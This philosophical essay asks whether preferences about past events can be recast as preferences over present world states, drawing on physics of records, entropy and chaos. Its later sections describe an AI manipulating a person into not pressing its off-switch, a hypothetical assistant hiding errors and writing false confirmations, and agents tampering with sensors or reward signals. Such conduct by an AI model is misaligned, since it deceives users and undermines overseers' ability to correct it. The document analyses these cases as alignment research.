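A homeowner who wants to know who laid her bricks can look for the building permit or ask the neighbours. She doesn't need to inspect the exact state of everything within twenty light-years, which nobody could do. A macroscopic version of the equivalence claim would rely on such evidence. In this version, every preference about large-scale events matches some ranking of present macrostates that people can tell apart. This is true exactly when any two courses of events that the agent ranks differently leave the world in different macrostates. Ngo doubted that they always do, because records can vanish. But there are also reasons to think that the world contains far more records than anyone needs.

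### How many traces an event leaves

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis imagines President Nixon pressing the nuclear launch button and a tiny miracle stopping the signal in the wire. No missiles fly, but pressing the button still leaves a fingerprint on it, a click on a tape recording, a slightly warmer wire, and light from the scene on its way into space. Removing all these traces would take many separate miracles.

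Lewis generalizes from such cases. Before an event, perhaps only one or two sets of conditions guarantee it, given the laws of nature. Afterwards, a great many separate sets of traces each guarantee that it happened. He calls this the asymmetry of overdetermination. If he is right, the macroscopic claim has more evidence than it needs, since the homeowner could lose her permit and her photographs and still have the trowel marks.

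Physics supports the idea that traces are abundant. Hartle considers a millimetre-sized grain of dust deep in intergalactic space, where about 10¹¹ photons left over from the early universe scatter off it every second. If the grain could be in either of two places a millimetre apart, the scattered radiation becomes almost completely different in the two cases within about a nanosecond, after only about a hundred photons have hit the grain.

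Jess Riedel, Wojciech Zurek and Michael Zwolak, in *The Objective Past of a Quantum Universe* (2016), emphasize that the environment often holds many copies of the same information, so several observers can examine different parts of it and reach the same conclusion about what happened. Riedel and colleagues use this redundancy to pick out the familiar past from the many incompatible sets of histories that quantum theory allows.

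A trace in the physicists' sense need not be readable, however. Hartle defines a record as anything existing at a single time that is closely correlated with a history, and notes that real records are never perfectly correlated with what they record. The photons that scattered off the dust grain meet his definition, but nobody will ever collect them. He adds that we can't expect to find records that make a past event certain in geology or human history. For example, we infer from surviving texts that the Romans first invaded Britain in 55 BC, which is very probable but not certain.

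### An egg that nobody cracked

Lewis made the stronger claim that traces and laws together guarantee the event. Adam Elga disputes this in *Counterfactuals, Dispositions, and Conscious Experience* (2001), arguing that processes in which entropy rises are extremely sensitive to small changes in their final conditions.

In Elga's example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot frying pan at 8:00, and five minutes later the egg is cooked. If we run the laws backwards from 8:05, the egg uncooks itself and jumps back into its shell. This happens only because every molecule in the egg, the pan and the air is moving in exactly the right way. If we shift a few molecules very slightly at 8:05 and run the laws backwards again, the egg will almost certainly stay in the pan. As we continue backwards, it will cool and rot, as a cooked egg normally does when time runs forwards.

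Viewed forward in time, this altered history has rotten matter turning by itself into a freshly cooked egg, and nobody ever cracks one. Yet at 8:05 the kitchen looks just as it does in our world, with the broken shell in the bin, and Gretta seems to remember cracking the egg. So all the readable traces, together with the laws of motion, do not guarantee that she cracked it.

One reply keeps most of Lewis's view. Lewis compared possible worlds partly by how well they obey our fundamental laws. The philosopher Jeffrey Dunn proposes also counting the laws of the special sciences, including the second law of thermodynamics. A world in which rotten food becomes fresh again would then be very unlike ours, even if it breaks no law of motion.

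An agent could similarly consider only histories in which entropy rises in the normal way. The eggshell would then be good evidence again. But this restriction is about the whole history, and nobody can infer it from the present state of a kitchen.

### The Past Hypothesis

Cases like the altered egg are common. For a half-melted ice cube in a warm room, nearly all the microstates that fit what we see lead to a more melted cube in ten minutes. The laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, so nearly all these microstates also came from a more melted cube ten minutes ago. The same reasoning applies to footprints, fossils and memories. If every microstate that fits the present macrostate is equally probable, our records most likely formed by chance, out of disorder.

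The usual remedy is an assumption about the beginning of the universe, which David Albert named the Past Hypothesis in *Time and Chance* (2000). Chen (2020), in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, sets out the resulting theory in three parts:

- The dynamical laws determine how microstates change.
- The Past Hypothesis places the universe at the Big Bang in a particular macrostate of extremely low entropy.
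- The Statistical Postulate makes all the microstates within that initial macrostate equally probable.

Together, these make it overwhelmingly likely that entropy has risen ever since. So the ice cube was probably less melted ten minutes ago, and someone probably cracked the egg.

Albert and the philosopher Barry Loewer also use the hypothesis to explain why records work. To learn something from an exposed photographic film, we need to know that it was blank beforehand, a condition they call its ready state. Learning about the ready state seems to require another record, which needs a ready state of its own, and so on. The low-entropy beginning stops this regress by acting as a ready state for the whole universe.

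Critics have attacked both the hypothesis and what Albert and Loewer do with it. Chen, who defends it, mentions technical objections by John Earman and Eric Winsberg and adds a problem of his own. In a universe that lasts long enough, random fluctuations may produce many copies of us. The Past Hypothesis doesn't determine which copy we are, so we also have to assume that we live between the Big Bang and the time when the universe first reaches equilibrium. But someone who thinks our surroundings are a large, temporary fluctuation can make a matching assumption about where we are, and Chen argues that we could not then use our evidence to decide between the two theories. His argument depends on the universe allowing such fluctuations, which is an open question.

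A more radical alternative does not need a special beginning. The physicist Adrian Kent has suggested that the quantum state evolves undisturbed to the end of time, and that a single measurement on the final state then selects the one history that is real. An event happens only if that measurement finds records of it. Adlam (2023) argues in *Disappearing Without a Trace* that this could explain why records form in only one direction of time. Kent's proposal would also make a form of the equivalence claim true by definition, since the initial state and the final outcome would together fix everything that ever happened. But it would not help anyone read the records, which might be photons that fly off into space and never interact with anything again.

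### Photographs and computers

An explanation that relies less on cosmology starts with how particular memories work. Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, object that Albert and Loewer's account covers only things whose entropy is rising, such as melting ice. The Earth's entropy stays roughly constant as it takes in sunlight and gives off heat, yet we know far more about the weather five weeks ago than five weeks from now.

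Wolpert and Kipper define a memory as any physical system whose present state gives information about the outside world at another time. They distinguish memories that work like a computer's from memories that work like a photograph. If we know which program a computer is running and what one part of its memory contains, we may be able to work out what another part contained a moment ago or will contain a moment from now. Such inferences work equally well in both directions in time, but they require knowing everything that affects the outcome.

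A photograph requires much less. Wolpert and Kipper's main example is a beach with a single line of footprints. If we know that the last high tide left the beach smooth, we can infer that somebody has walked across it since, without knowing the positions of the sand grains or the plans of everyone in town.

The smoothing makes the footprints a record of the past. High tide turns many different patterns in the sand into the same flat surface, as Landauer's reset turns a 0 or a 1 into a 1. The surface loses entropy, but the sea and the sand together gain more than it loses, so total entropy rises. A process that raises total entropy happens only from past to future, so the smooth sand, which is the ready state, always comes before the footprints.

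The ready state can be disordered. If stones on a cave floor spell out "Help!", the ready state is the random scatter in which stones normally lie. Wolpert and Kipper think human memory probably works like a photograph too, partly because it covers only the past, though they note that much about how brains store information is still unknown.

Their distinction also separates two versions of the equivalence claim. The microstate version treats the whole universe as a computer's memory, from which someone who knew every detail and every law could calculate any earlier moment. The macroscopic version relies on records like photographs. It requires much less knowledge, but it covers only events that left a mark on something in a ready state.

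Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, explain the direction of memory without requiring a reset. They imagine a sealed box of particles, most of which start in the left of two chambers joined by a narrow gap. A small rotor in the gap turns one notch whenever a particle passes through. Nothing in the box dissipates heat, and its laws work both forward and backward in time. The rotor's present position minus its starting position gives the net number of particles that have crossed to the right. Its final position minus its present one gives the net number that will cross later, so the rotor might seem to record the future too.

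Mlodinow and Brun reject this because a real memory must work for more than one state of the world. A camera whose chip could record only one exact scene would be useless. The rotor still counts correctly if someone shifts the particles slightly at the start. But if someone shifts them slightly at the end and runs the laws backwards, the particles spread out evenly in that direction too instead of gathering on the left, just as the egg stayed in the pan. The rotor would therefore work as a memory of the future only for one precise arrangement of the particles.

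Researchers can now study how records form in reversible worlds small enough to calculate completely. In *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, Ebtekar (2021) argued that the second law alone cannot explain why memories concern the past, and designed reversible automata to study what else is needed. In *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2024) described an even simpler world. A walker starts at position 0 and moves by −1, 0 or 1 at each step, depending on hidden variables. After the first step, a memory initially set to 0 copies the walker's position, and the walker then takes a second step.

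If the walker ends at 0, it is equally likely to have been at −1, 0 or 1 after the first step. The memory shows which position it was. When the same world runs backwards, the walker moves to exactly the position stored in the memory, without any contact with the memory, and then returns to 0. This happens because the hidden variables are still correlated with the first run. If someone replaces them with fresh random values, the walker moves at random instead.

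Ebtekar and Hutter define a record as something that matches another system's state at some time, whatever rules that system follows. Nothing can record the future in this sense, because the other system could always take one more random step after the last contact between them. They also think Wolpert and Kipper overstate the importance of entropy. Almost every real process produces some, and Bennett showed that resetting a memory need not produce any in principle. Both accounts still agree that a record is informative only because of conditions before it formed, which is what matters for the equivalence claim.

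### Records cannot vouch for themselves

To check a record, we need to know what happened in the past, which we usually learn from other records. *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) argues that this circularity is unavoidable, so at some point we have to assume that records are reliable. For example, the squiggles in a lab notebook cannot establish by themselves that anyone did the experiments.

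They are responding to the idea of a Boltzmann brain, an imaginary brain that forms by chance out of disorder, with false memories of a life. Some physicists have argued that, given the laws of physics and our present data, we are probably such brains. But we know those laws only from records of past experiments. If we trust the records, we have good reason to believe that the past was real. If we don't, we have no reason to believe the laws, and the argument fails.

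Wolpert and colleagues also find that the Past Hypothesis and the Boltzmann brain hypothesis have the same mathematical form. Both describe the universe's entropy as a random process that runs the same way in either direction of time, and both fix its value at a single moment, which is the Big Bang in the Past Hypothesis and the present in the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. They add a "1000 CE" version, which fixes entropy in that year. If entropy was at its lowest then, a chronicle from 1200 could still be good evidence about 1100, but the texts about Caesar's landing in 55 BC would be worthless as evidence.

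They take no position on which hypothesis is true and say that physics alone cannot settle which data to rely on. Anyone who ranks present macrostates to express a wish about the past must therefore also assume something about the past. The building permit favours the homeowner only if documents like it usually come from real applications, which the permit itself does not show.

This requirement is modest in daily life, since nobody can plan a journey or do an experiment without trusting some records, but it is a more serious problem for the claim that the present alone encodes the past. Hartle reached a similar result for a single quantum branch, whose past depends on the initial state of the universe as well as on the branch's present state.

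### How fast a record decays

Even a record that started out perfectly reliable can become useless. Suppose that a one-bit record shows whether the homeowner laid her own bricks, and that in each period the bit has a 1% chance of flipping. It is right whenever the number of flips so far is even. Each period multiplies its advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.98, so after n periods the chance that it is right is

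(1 + 0.98ⁿ) / 2.

If both answers were equally likely at the start, the record initially reduces a reader's uncertainty about the past by one bit. After 100 periods, it is right about 57% of the time and reduces that uncertainty by only about 0.013 bits.

Copies help a great deal. The last column of the table shows how often a majority vote among 1,001 copies is right if the copies flip independently.

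| Periods | One copy right | Information in one copy | Majority of 1,001 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 0.56 bits | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 57% | 0.013 bits | 99.999% |
| 200 | 50.9% | 0.0002 bits | 71% |
| 300 | 50.1% | 0.000004 bits | 53% |
| 500 | 50.002% | About a billionth of a bit | 50.05% |

After 100 periods, each copy is nearly worthless, but a vote among them is almost certain to be right. By 500 periods, the vote is hardly better than a coin toss. For it to be right 99% of the time then, there would have to be about 3.2 billion copies. The number required doubles roughly every 17 periods, so making a thousand times as many copies extends the life of the record by only about 170 periods. The huge number of traces that Lewis and Hartle describe is therefore less reassuring, at least where those traces decay at a steady rate.

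The decay follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If a record's next state depends on the past only through its present state, plus unrelated noise, the record can lose information about the past but never gain any. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel applied such reasoning to evolution in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2014). They considered Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the present one. For a broad class of these, the information a living species carries about an ancestor's state shrinks towards zero as the ancestor becomes more remote.

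None of this contradicts a one-to-one law, because the lost information passes into the record's surroundings, as it does when a computer resets its memory. But it is then spread over too many particles for anyone to read, and the macroscopic claim is only about what people can read.

Real records decay at different rates. Ebtekar and Hutter observe that people can keep precise weather records for millennia, whereas forecasts become unreliable after about a week. A record can last because it is hard to disturb, like an inscription in stone, or because someone repairs it. If an archivist compares the 1,001 copies every 100 periods and corrects them all to match the majority, the archive is still right more than 99.99% of the time after 500 periods.

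Correcting a wrong copy erases information about how it went wrong, which normally releases heat, as Landauer showed. Somebody also has to keep making the repairs. Copies are rarely as independent as the calculation assumes. If a fire has a 0.1% chance of burning the whole archive in each period, the archive has only about a 61% chance of surviving 500 periods, however many copies it holds.

### A thousand years of readers

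These problems are especially severe in the thousand-year book example from Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. A writer wants their book to be read in each of a thousand years, so a single year without a reader means the goal has failed.

Suppose each year's reading of a book leaves one library slip, and each slip has a 1% chance of being lost in each later year. After a thousand years, about 100 slips will remain on average, most of them from the last two centuries. The slip from the first year has about one chance in 23,000 of surviving. A missing slip would prove little about whether anyone read the book that year, because the slip might have been lost. For a 99% chance that at least one slip survives from every year, each year's reading would have to leave about 164,000 slips.

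General knowledge can sometimes fill gaps in the records. Few people doubt that somebody read the *Iliad* in every one of the last thousand years, though hardly anyone could name a reader for 1237. They infer it from the number of manuscripts and from what schools taught. This works for a book that always had many readers. But an obscure book may have gone unread for one year in the fourteenth century, and today's libraries, reviews and beliefs could easily be the same whether or not anyone read it that year.

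The macroscopic version of the equivalence claim is therefore false as a general thesis. It fails for the obscure book and for countless smaller matters, such as which foot the first Roman soldier to land in Britain put on the beach first. Records support only a narrower claim, about particular events, up to a particular date and with a certain chance of error. The homeowner's wish to have laid her own bricks probably matches some readable feature of the world twenty years later, but it may match nothing readable after two thousand years. Under a deterministic one-to-one law, by contrast, a ranking of microstates at any date would represent her wish equally well.

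People can keep a record readable for longer by planning ahead. The author could leave money for a librarian to keep a white stone on a shelf as long as the book has a reader every year, and to remove it for good after the first year without one. The stone would record in one bit whether the book had been read every year of the millennium, so no one would need to store a thousand years of slips. A single stone might get lost, so it would be safer to pay several libraries to keep stones and check one another's shelves. But the arrangement has to begin in the first year, because a librarian who starts in the fifth century can't find out whether the book went unread in the second.

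## Whether caring about records is caring about what happened

The librarian who keeps a white stone on the shelf could also leave it there after a year in which nobody opened the book. The stone would then be worthless to an author who wants readers, but it would satisfy an author who only wanted it to be on the shelf in a thousand years. Gluing it down would have served the second author just as well, for less money. So even when a record is good enough to stand in for a past event, wanting the record can differ from wanting the event, and the two wishes lead to different actions as soon as somebody can fake the record.

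### The logbook

The commenter under *Consequentialism & corrigibility* who imagined a logbook thought that Byrnes's distinction between preferences about future states and other preferences failed. States contain records, so the state of the world long after a course of action can depend on what happened along the way. In the clearest case, an author writes every event into a book as it happens. An agent that cares about histories can then rank the book's possible contents at some distant date, which is a way of ranking future states. The commenter saw one difference, that this translation works only if the book is accurate, but held that nobody could manipulate all the world's records consistently and in secret.

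Byrnes answered with two limiting cases. If the agent can hack the book, it will, and it will look like any other agent pursuing a goal, because hacking the book is one more step towards a future result. If the book is perfect and unhackable, Byrnes finds it more helpful to say that the agent cares about histories, and that the book is a detail of how the designers gave the agent that preference. He replied similarly when someone asked about an agent that cares about its own future memory. If the memory is perfect and unhackable, it is one way to build an agent that cares about histories, though probably not a good one in practice.

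Suppose an ordinary software assistant installs a program for a user, and its goal is a log without error messages. It can send the messages somewhere the user never looks, which works if the user takes silence for success. If the user expects a confirmation after every step, the assistant would also have to write false confirmations to keep the user from noticing.

Byrnes's second case does not fit well with his view that a preference is the standard an agent uses to choose between plans. By that definition, an agent that compares plans by what the book will contain has a preference about the book, however secure the book is. A perfect book guarantees only that the agent acts as if it cared about events. That may be all its designers need, and Byrnes's description is useful to them. But the agent would tamper with the book if that ever became possible.

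### Between the two cases

Most real records are neither open to everyone nor perfectly secure. Someone can forge a building permit, but it takes some effort. An invented example, from neither Byrnes nor the commenter, shows what happens with such records.

An agent can do a task, such as laying the bricks of a house, which lowers its utility by 0.6. Doing the task also produces k independent records, with no further loss. The agent can instead skip the task and forge the records, losing 0.05 for each one. A records-ranker gains 1 if all k records show that it did the task, while a history-ranker gains 1 if it really did the task. Doing nothing gives either agent a utility of 0.

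The records-ranker gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 from doing the task and 1 − 0.05k from forging, so it forges when k is below 12 and does the task when k is above 12. The history-ranker also gets 0.4 from doing the task, but forging only costs it money, so it never forges.

| Number of records | Value of forging to the records-ranker | What the records-ranker does | What the history-ranker does |
|---|---|---|---|
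| 1 | 0.95 | Forges | Does the task |
| 6 | 0.70 | Forges | Does the task |
| 12 | 0.40 | Either | Does the task |
| 13 | 0.35 | Does the task | Does the task |
| 20 | 0 | Does the task | Does the task |

With 13 records or more, both agents lay bricks, and an observer watching them can't tell them apart. They still want different things, which a change in circumstances would reveal. Suppose there are 20 records and better tools cut the cost of forging each one to 0.02. Forging is now worth 0.6 to the records-ranker, so it stops building and forges the records, while the history-ranker goes on building. Or suppose there are 13 records at the original cost, both agents have finished the work, and a fire destroys the archive. The history-ranker has lost nothing it cares about, but the records-ranker would forge replacements for the true records that burned, at a total cost of 0.65.

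The consistency problem the commenter raised makes forging harder than these numbers imply. Suppose each forgery has a 5% chance of exposure, and one exposed forgery ruins the whole set. Forging six records is then worth 0.95⁶ − 0.30, or about 0.44, which is still better than doing the task. Forging seven is worth only about 0.35, so the records-ranker now becomes honest at seven records instead of thirteen.

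Other facts make forging easier. Twenty certificates that an office prints from one database are not independent, because a single false entry changes them all. The agent also has to forge only the records that its ranking depends on, and natural decay may already have removed some of the evidence that would expose the forgery. The difficulty of falsifying every record on Earth is therefore a safeguard only if the agent's preference covers all those records, rather than one logbook.

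Above the threshold, the records-ranker does the task only because forging is hard. In a later exchange under *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a critic argued that a powerful enough optimizer will get around or remove any constraint that isn't part of what it is optimizing. Byrnes maintained that an agent uses only the methods it wants to use. The critic's warning applies to the records-ranker, which would forge if forging were easier, while Byrnes's reply applies to an agent that objects to forging itself. A preference over histories can include that objection because the forging is part of the history.

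The history-ranker in the example, however, avoids forgery only because a forged record would gain it nothing, not because it is honest on principle. If it needed money for bricks and could get a bank loan with a false permit, it might well forge the permit.

It might also arrange the events themselves in ways nobody intended. Byrnes described someone whose first choice is not to press an AI's off-switch now, whose second is to press it and have the AI turn off, and whose last is to press it and have the AI stay on. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with this ranking has a reason to manipulate the person into not pressing the switch. The AI would not have to falsify any record, and the resulting history would be the one ranked highest. To fix this, Byrnes proposed ranking whole histories by whether the AI is being corrigible in them, with a low score for manipulation.

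### Why nobody can forge a microstate

The two agents differ only because forged records can match true ones. If the system is closed and its law is one-to-one, two different histories can't lead to the same complete microstate.

Suppose the lamp in the two-bit world was never lit, but a forger comes in from outside and warms the room. The lamp and the heat bit are now exactly as they would be if the lamp had been lit. But the closed system has to include the forger, just as it had to include the player with the Rubik's cube, and the forger may still carry a trace of the forgery, such as a used match.

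Throwing the match away is another event that leaves its own trace. Each step of a cover-up can make the difference harder to detect but cannot remove it.

A forger therefore can't gain under the state ranking derived from a history preference, because the microstate that follows a forgery could only have come from a past that includes the forgery. The commenter's claim that nobody can falsify everything is strictly true of microstates under these assumptions. For records that people can read, the claim is about how hard falsification is, which depends on the forger's skill.

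### The experience machine and the rainforest

Some of the records an agent might forge are in its own head. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. Someone could float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expects most of us to refuse to plug in for life, partly because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

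A preference about one's own future memories is a reason to plug into the experience machine, because the machine can supply memories as good as anyone wants. This corresponds to the version of the brick-laying example with a single record that is easy to forge. Someone who refuses to plug in must care about something besides their future memories.

Not everyone would refuse the machine. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had always been in such a machine. Nearly half said they would stay, and almost nine in ten said so if their real life was in a prison. De Brigard suggests that people prefer the life they are used to, which would also explain why they are reluctant to plug in. His results weaken the case that nearly everyone values reality above experience. But to show that the two preferences differ,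 it is enough that some people would refuse the machine for Nozick's reason.

Byrnes describes such a person, Sally, who is trying to save the rainforest. He was answering a commenter who feared that the planning part of an AI trained to satisfy a recognizer of corrigible behaviour would learn to fool the recognizer. Byrnes replied that Sally judges each plan, as she understands it, by her own concept of saving the rainforest, and that no outside detector tells her whether she has succeeded. She would firmly refuse an experience machine, or a device that would make her believe she had saved the rainforest.

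Sally stays out of the machine because, before choosing a plan, she applies her present concept of saving the rainforest to what she predicts will happen to the forest. She can foresee that if she enters, loggers will cut down the forest while she believes it is safe, so the plan scores badly. An agent that scored the plan by how satisfied it would be afterwards would enter. Byrnes also assumes that Sally wants to go on wanting to save the rainforest, so she won't choose a plan that changes her goal to an easier one.

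Sally's refusal doesn't show that she has a history preference, though. Nozick also imagines a result machine, which would produce in the world any result that a person could have produced. Sally would presumably use it, since the forest would really be safe. The homeowner who wants to have laid her own bricks would refuse both machines, because the experience machine would leave her without a house and the result machine would give her one she hadn't built. So refusing false memories shows only that someone cares about the world outside their head, and they may still care only about its future state.

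An agent's internal concept of its goal can also go wrong even if the agent would never falsify a record. Byrnes gives Sally a colleague, Ahmed, who is also trying to save the rainforest. They might disagree about whether the rainforest would be saved if someone moved every tree and animal to another planet, where they thrived, or if someone razed it but ran a simulation of every atom. Each would then think the other was exploiting a flaw in their own idea of the goal. Byrnes accepts that this is a real problem.

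### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) put the experience machine into mathematical form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their idealized agent alternates between acting and receiving observations from its environment. Each observation passes through a delusion box, a program that can change it before it reaches the agent. The agent can write this program itself.

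Ring and Orseau consider what different agents would do with the box:

- A reinforcement-learning agent, which seeks a reward that arrives as part of its observations, programs the box to show the highest reward at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a certain pattern of observations, programs the box to show that pattern.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which wants to predict its next observation correctly, makes the observations trivially easy to predict.
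- A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that teach it about its environment. It has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from a display it has programmed itself.

All these agents have utility functions that can depend on the whole sequence of past actions and observations, so formally they all have preferences over histories. But that history is the agent's own record of what it did and saw. The agent can influence what gets recorded, and most of these agents fill the record with fabricated observations. Replacing a preference about the latest observation with one about all observations so far therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent cares about what happened.

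Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem with diagrams of cause and effect. Suppose designers want an agent to collect diamonds. The agent's actions affect where the diamonds are, which affects what a sensor detects, and a reward function turns the sensor's output into a reward. Because the reward depends on the sensor's output and not directly on the diamonds, the agent can raise it by moving diamonds or by interfering with the sensor. They distinguish interfering with the sensor from tampering with the reward function itself, where the agent changes the rule so that, for example, rocks earn as much as diamonds.

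To address tampering with the rule, they describe an agent that judges futures by its current reward function, not by whichever one it would have later. This is the formal counterpart of Sally's refusal to let anyone change her goal. One of their remedies for tampering with the signal is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. An agent that knows it has covered the sensor with a picture of diamonds doesn't believe there are more diamonds. As with Sally, this works only if the agent judges plans by what it now expects to happen. If it cared about its later beliefs as such, it would have a reason to corrupt them.

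Another remedy is a history preference over observations, where the reward depends on the whole history of observations and actions. This can defeat some forgeries. A reward function that receives only the latest image can't distinguish a room full of diamonds from a picture of one. If it also receives the earlier steps, in which the agent picked up the picture and carried it to the sensor, it can withhold the reward.

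These results concern idealized agents and don't measure how often any existing system tampers with its reward. They show how much a preference over histories depends on what the history contains. If somebody hung the picture in front of the sensor before the agent's first observation, every image the agent received would be false, and no entry in its log would show why.

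## What an agent that cannot observe microstates can prefer and act on

An agent that has looked at a picture of diamonds since its first observation can't learn from its log whether the room contains real diamonds, but it can still want the room to contain some. People are in a similar position with much of the past, and with almost everything about the present at the scale of molecules. Even if some ranking of microstates matches their wishes exactly, they can see only which macrostate the world is in, so it matters to them whether a preference over histories can be rewritten as a ranking of macrostates.

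### A test for macrostates

Let c be the coarse-graining, the function that assigns each microstate to its macrostate. A utility function U over histories reduces to a utility function v over macrostates if

v(c(sₙ)) = U(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ)

for every history that could occur. Such a v exists exactly when any two possible histories that end in the same macrostate have the same utility. Otherwise v would need two values for one macrostate.

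Under a one-to-one law, different histories can't end in the same microstate, but they can end in the same macrostate. In the two-bit lamp world, an observer who can't see the heat bit finds the same dark lamp after one step in a cold room, whether or not the lamp was lit before. So no function of the lamp's final state can distinguish the two histories.

Averaging over histories doesn't help. If the lamp starts lit 95% of the time in a cold room, v could give "lamp dark" a value of 0.95, the average utility of the histories that end there. But v would give the same value even when the lamp was never lit, so an agent that maximized v would have no reason to light it.

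The observer can still describe the wish without mentioning heat. "Lit, then dark" and "dark, then dark" are different sequences of macrostates that end in the same macrostate, and an agent that knows nothing about the heat bit can prefer the first.

### Lighting a lamp that will be dark anyway

An agent can have such a preference without observing anything. A sailor's widow can hope that her husband didn't suffer, even though she knows that nobody will ever find the ship.

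To act on a preference, an agent needs a model that connects its actions to probable histories. Suppose the lamp is off, the room is cold, and the agent can press a switch just before the first step. Pressing costs 0.1 in utility and lights the lamp 95% of the time. If the agent does nothing, a fault in the wiring lights the lamp 2% of the time. The agent gains 1 if the lamp was lit before the step and 0 if it wasn't. The expected utilities are

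- pressing: 0.95 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.85
- not pressing: 0.02 × 1 = 0.02.

The agent should press the switch, although the lamp will be dark after the step whatever it does. It doesn't need to know anything about heat. An agent with the equivalent microstate preference, here that the heat bit be 1 after the step, would get the same two numbers, but it would need to know how the lamp affects the heat bit. An agent that ranks only the lamp's final states would never press, because pressing carries a penalty of 0.1 and doesn't change the lamp's final state.

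Checking whether the wish came true is harder. An agent that remembers pressing the switch can be 95% confident that the lamp was lit, but the dark lamp can't add to that confidence or show that the model is wrong. If the bulb burned out last week, the agent will keep pressing the switch and losing 0.1 each time for no benefit. Pressing is worthwhile only if it lights the lamp more than 12% of the time, and the agent could have learned that only from readable evidence, perhaps from an earlier day when somebody watched the lamp. So an agent can act without evidence about this particular event, but it needs other evidence to support its model.

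Inferring another agent's preference also takes readable evidence. An observer who sees only a dark lamp and an agent that is 0.1 worse off will think the agent has wasted its money. One who sees the agent press the switch can guess that it wanted the lamp lit, or perhaps the room warm. Offering the agent a heater for 0.05 would help distinguish the two, since an agent that wanted warmth should prefer the heater to the switch, while one that wanted the lamp lit would have no use for it.

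### A gram of matter four light years away

A thermometer would reveal the one hidden bit in the lamp world. Real rooms contain far more hidden detail, and small errors about it grow. In a chaotic system, an error of size ε typically grows to about εe^(Λt) after time t, where Λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Each extra decimal place of precision therefore extends the period over which a calculation stays accurate by the same amount.

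In 1914 the mathematician Émile Borel argued that moving a gram of matter by one centimetre, far outside the solar system, would quickly change the paths of the molecules in a gas on Earth. *Entropy?* (2017) gives a popular version in which the mass is on Sirius. If the gram is four light years away, moving it changes the acceleration of a molecule on Earth by only about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁵ metres per second per second. Nearly all of that change is the same for neighbouring molecules, so it doesn't affect how they collide. The remaining difference shifts one molecule relative to the next by roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁸ metres before they meet.

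Gravity takes four years to arrive, so this shift depends on how the gram moved four years ago. Collisions then magnify the shift. Because molecules are round, hitting one slightly off the expected point changes the angle of the rebound, and by the next collision the error is a few hundred times larger. After about 40 collisions, which take some six billionths of a second, a molecule misses another that it would otherwise have hit. For a single electron at the edge of the universe, Hammett's notes on chaos give a figure of about 60 collisions.

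These examples show that nobody can follow a gas's molecules while treating the gas as a closed system. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics*, argues that the calculation fails even if nothing outside disturbs the system. He starts from an uncertainty of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the Planck length, below which many physicists think distances have no meaning. On a cautious estimate, each collision in air multiplies the uncertainty by ten. After 25 collisions it is as large as a molecule, and after 35 it is visible to the naked eye. A molecule in air collides about five billion times a second, so 35 collisions take less than a hundred-millionth of a second.

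Givental also simulated a ball bouncing without friction on a square table, four metres wide, with a round obstacle in the middle. He ran it twice, changing only the obstacle's radius, from one metre to one metre plus 10⁻³⁵ metres. The two paths visibly separated around the thirtieth bounce off the obstacle, which took less than nine seconds at 20 metres per second.

Errors grow just as fast when the calculation runs backwards, the direction that matters for the equivalence claim. By Givental's figures, working out where the molecules in a room were one second ago would require knowing each starting quantity to about five billion decimal places.

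Givental draws the stronger conclusion that the past itself is not definite, because the same present state could have come from different past states. This is a good objection to treating exact classical positions and velocities as the complete present, but it doesn't show that the laws take different pasts to the same present. The limits on precision come from quantum theory, and if the Schrödinger equation always holds, different quantum states of a closed system still evolve into different states.

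Chaos is much less of an obstacle to someone who wants to act. Hammett remarks that no butterfly can make it snow in New York in July. It might change the number of rainy days that month from seven to six. People can use the chance of rain to plan a picnic without tracking molecules.

Ebtekar's reversible automata show how reliable probabilities can arise from a deterministic law. Each cell contains an endless string of digits, only one of which affects the visible part of the world at any step. The law then moves the string along by one place, so a new digit takes effect at the next step. If the digits were random at the start, then for an observer who sees only the visible part, each visible situation has fixed probabilities of leading to others. Those probabilities are the same everywhere and at all times, and the observer could not improve on them by learning more about the visible past.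 Ebtekar adds that this isn't quite true of our world, where microscopic theories predict some things better.

### Observers inside the world they observe

Even with better instruments, an agent could not observe the complete microstate, because the instruments are part of the world too. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or random.

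*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that, in the classical case, an observer cannot distinguish every state of the whole because it has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. If an observer is made of ten bits and the world contains one more, the observer has 1,024 possible states and the world has 2,048. Any conclusion the observer reaches must be present in its own ten bits, so it can reach at most 1,024 different conclusions about the world's 2,048 states.

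Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, shows a related result, that every observer has some definite yes-or-no properties it can't observe perfectly. The proof uses a diagonal argument, which constructs a question that defeats any proposed way of answering it. The problem is roughly like that of a machine that has to display "yes" if its display is about to show "no", and "no" otherwise.

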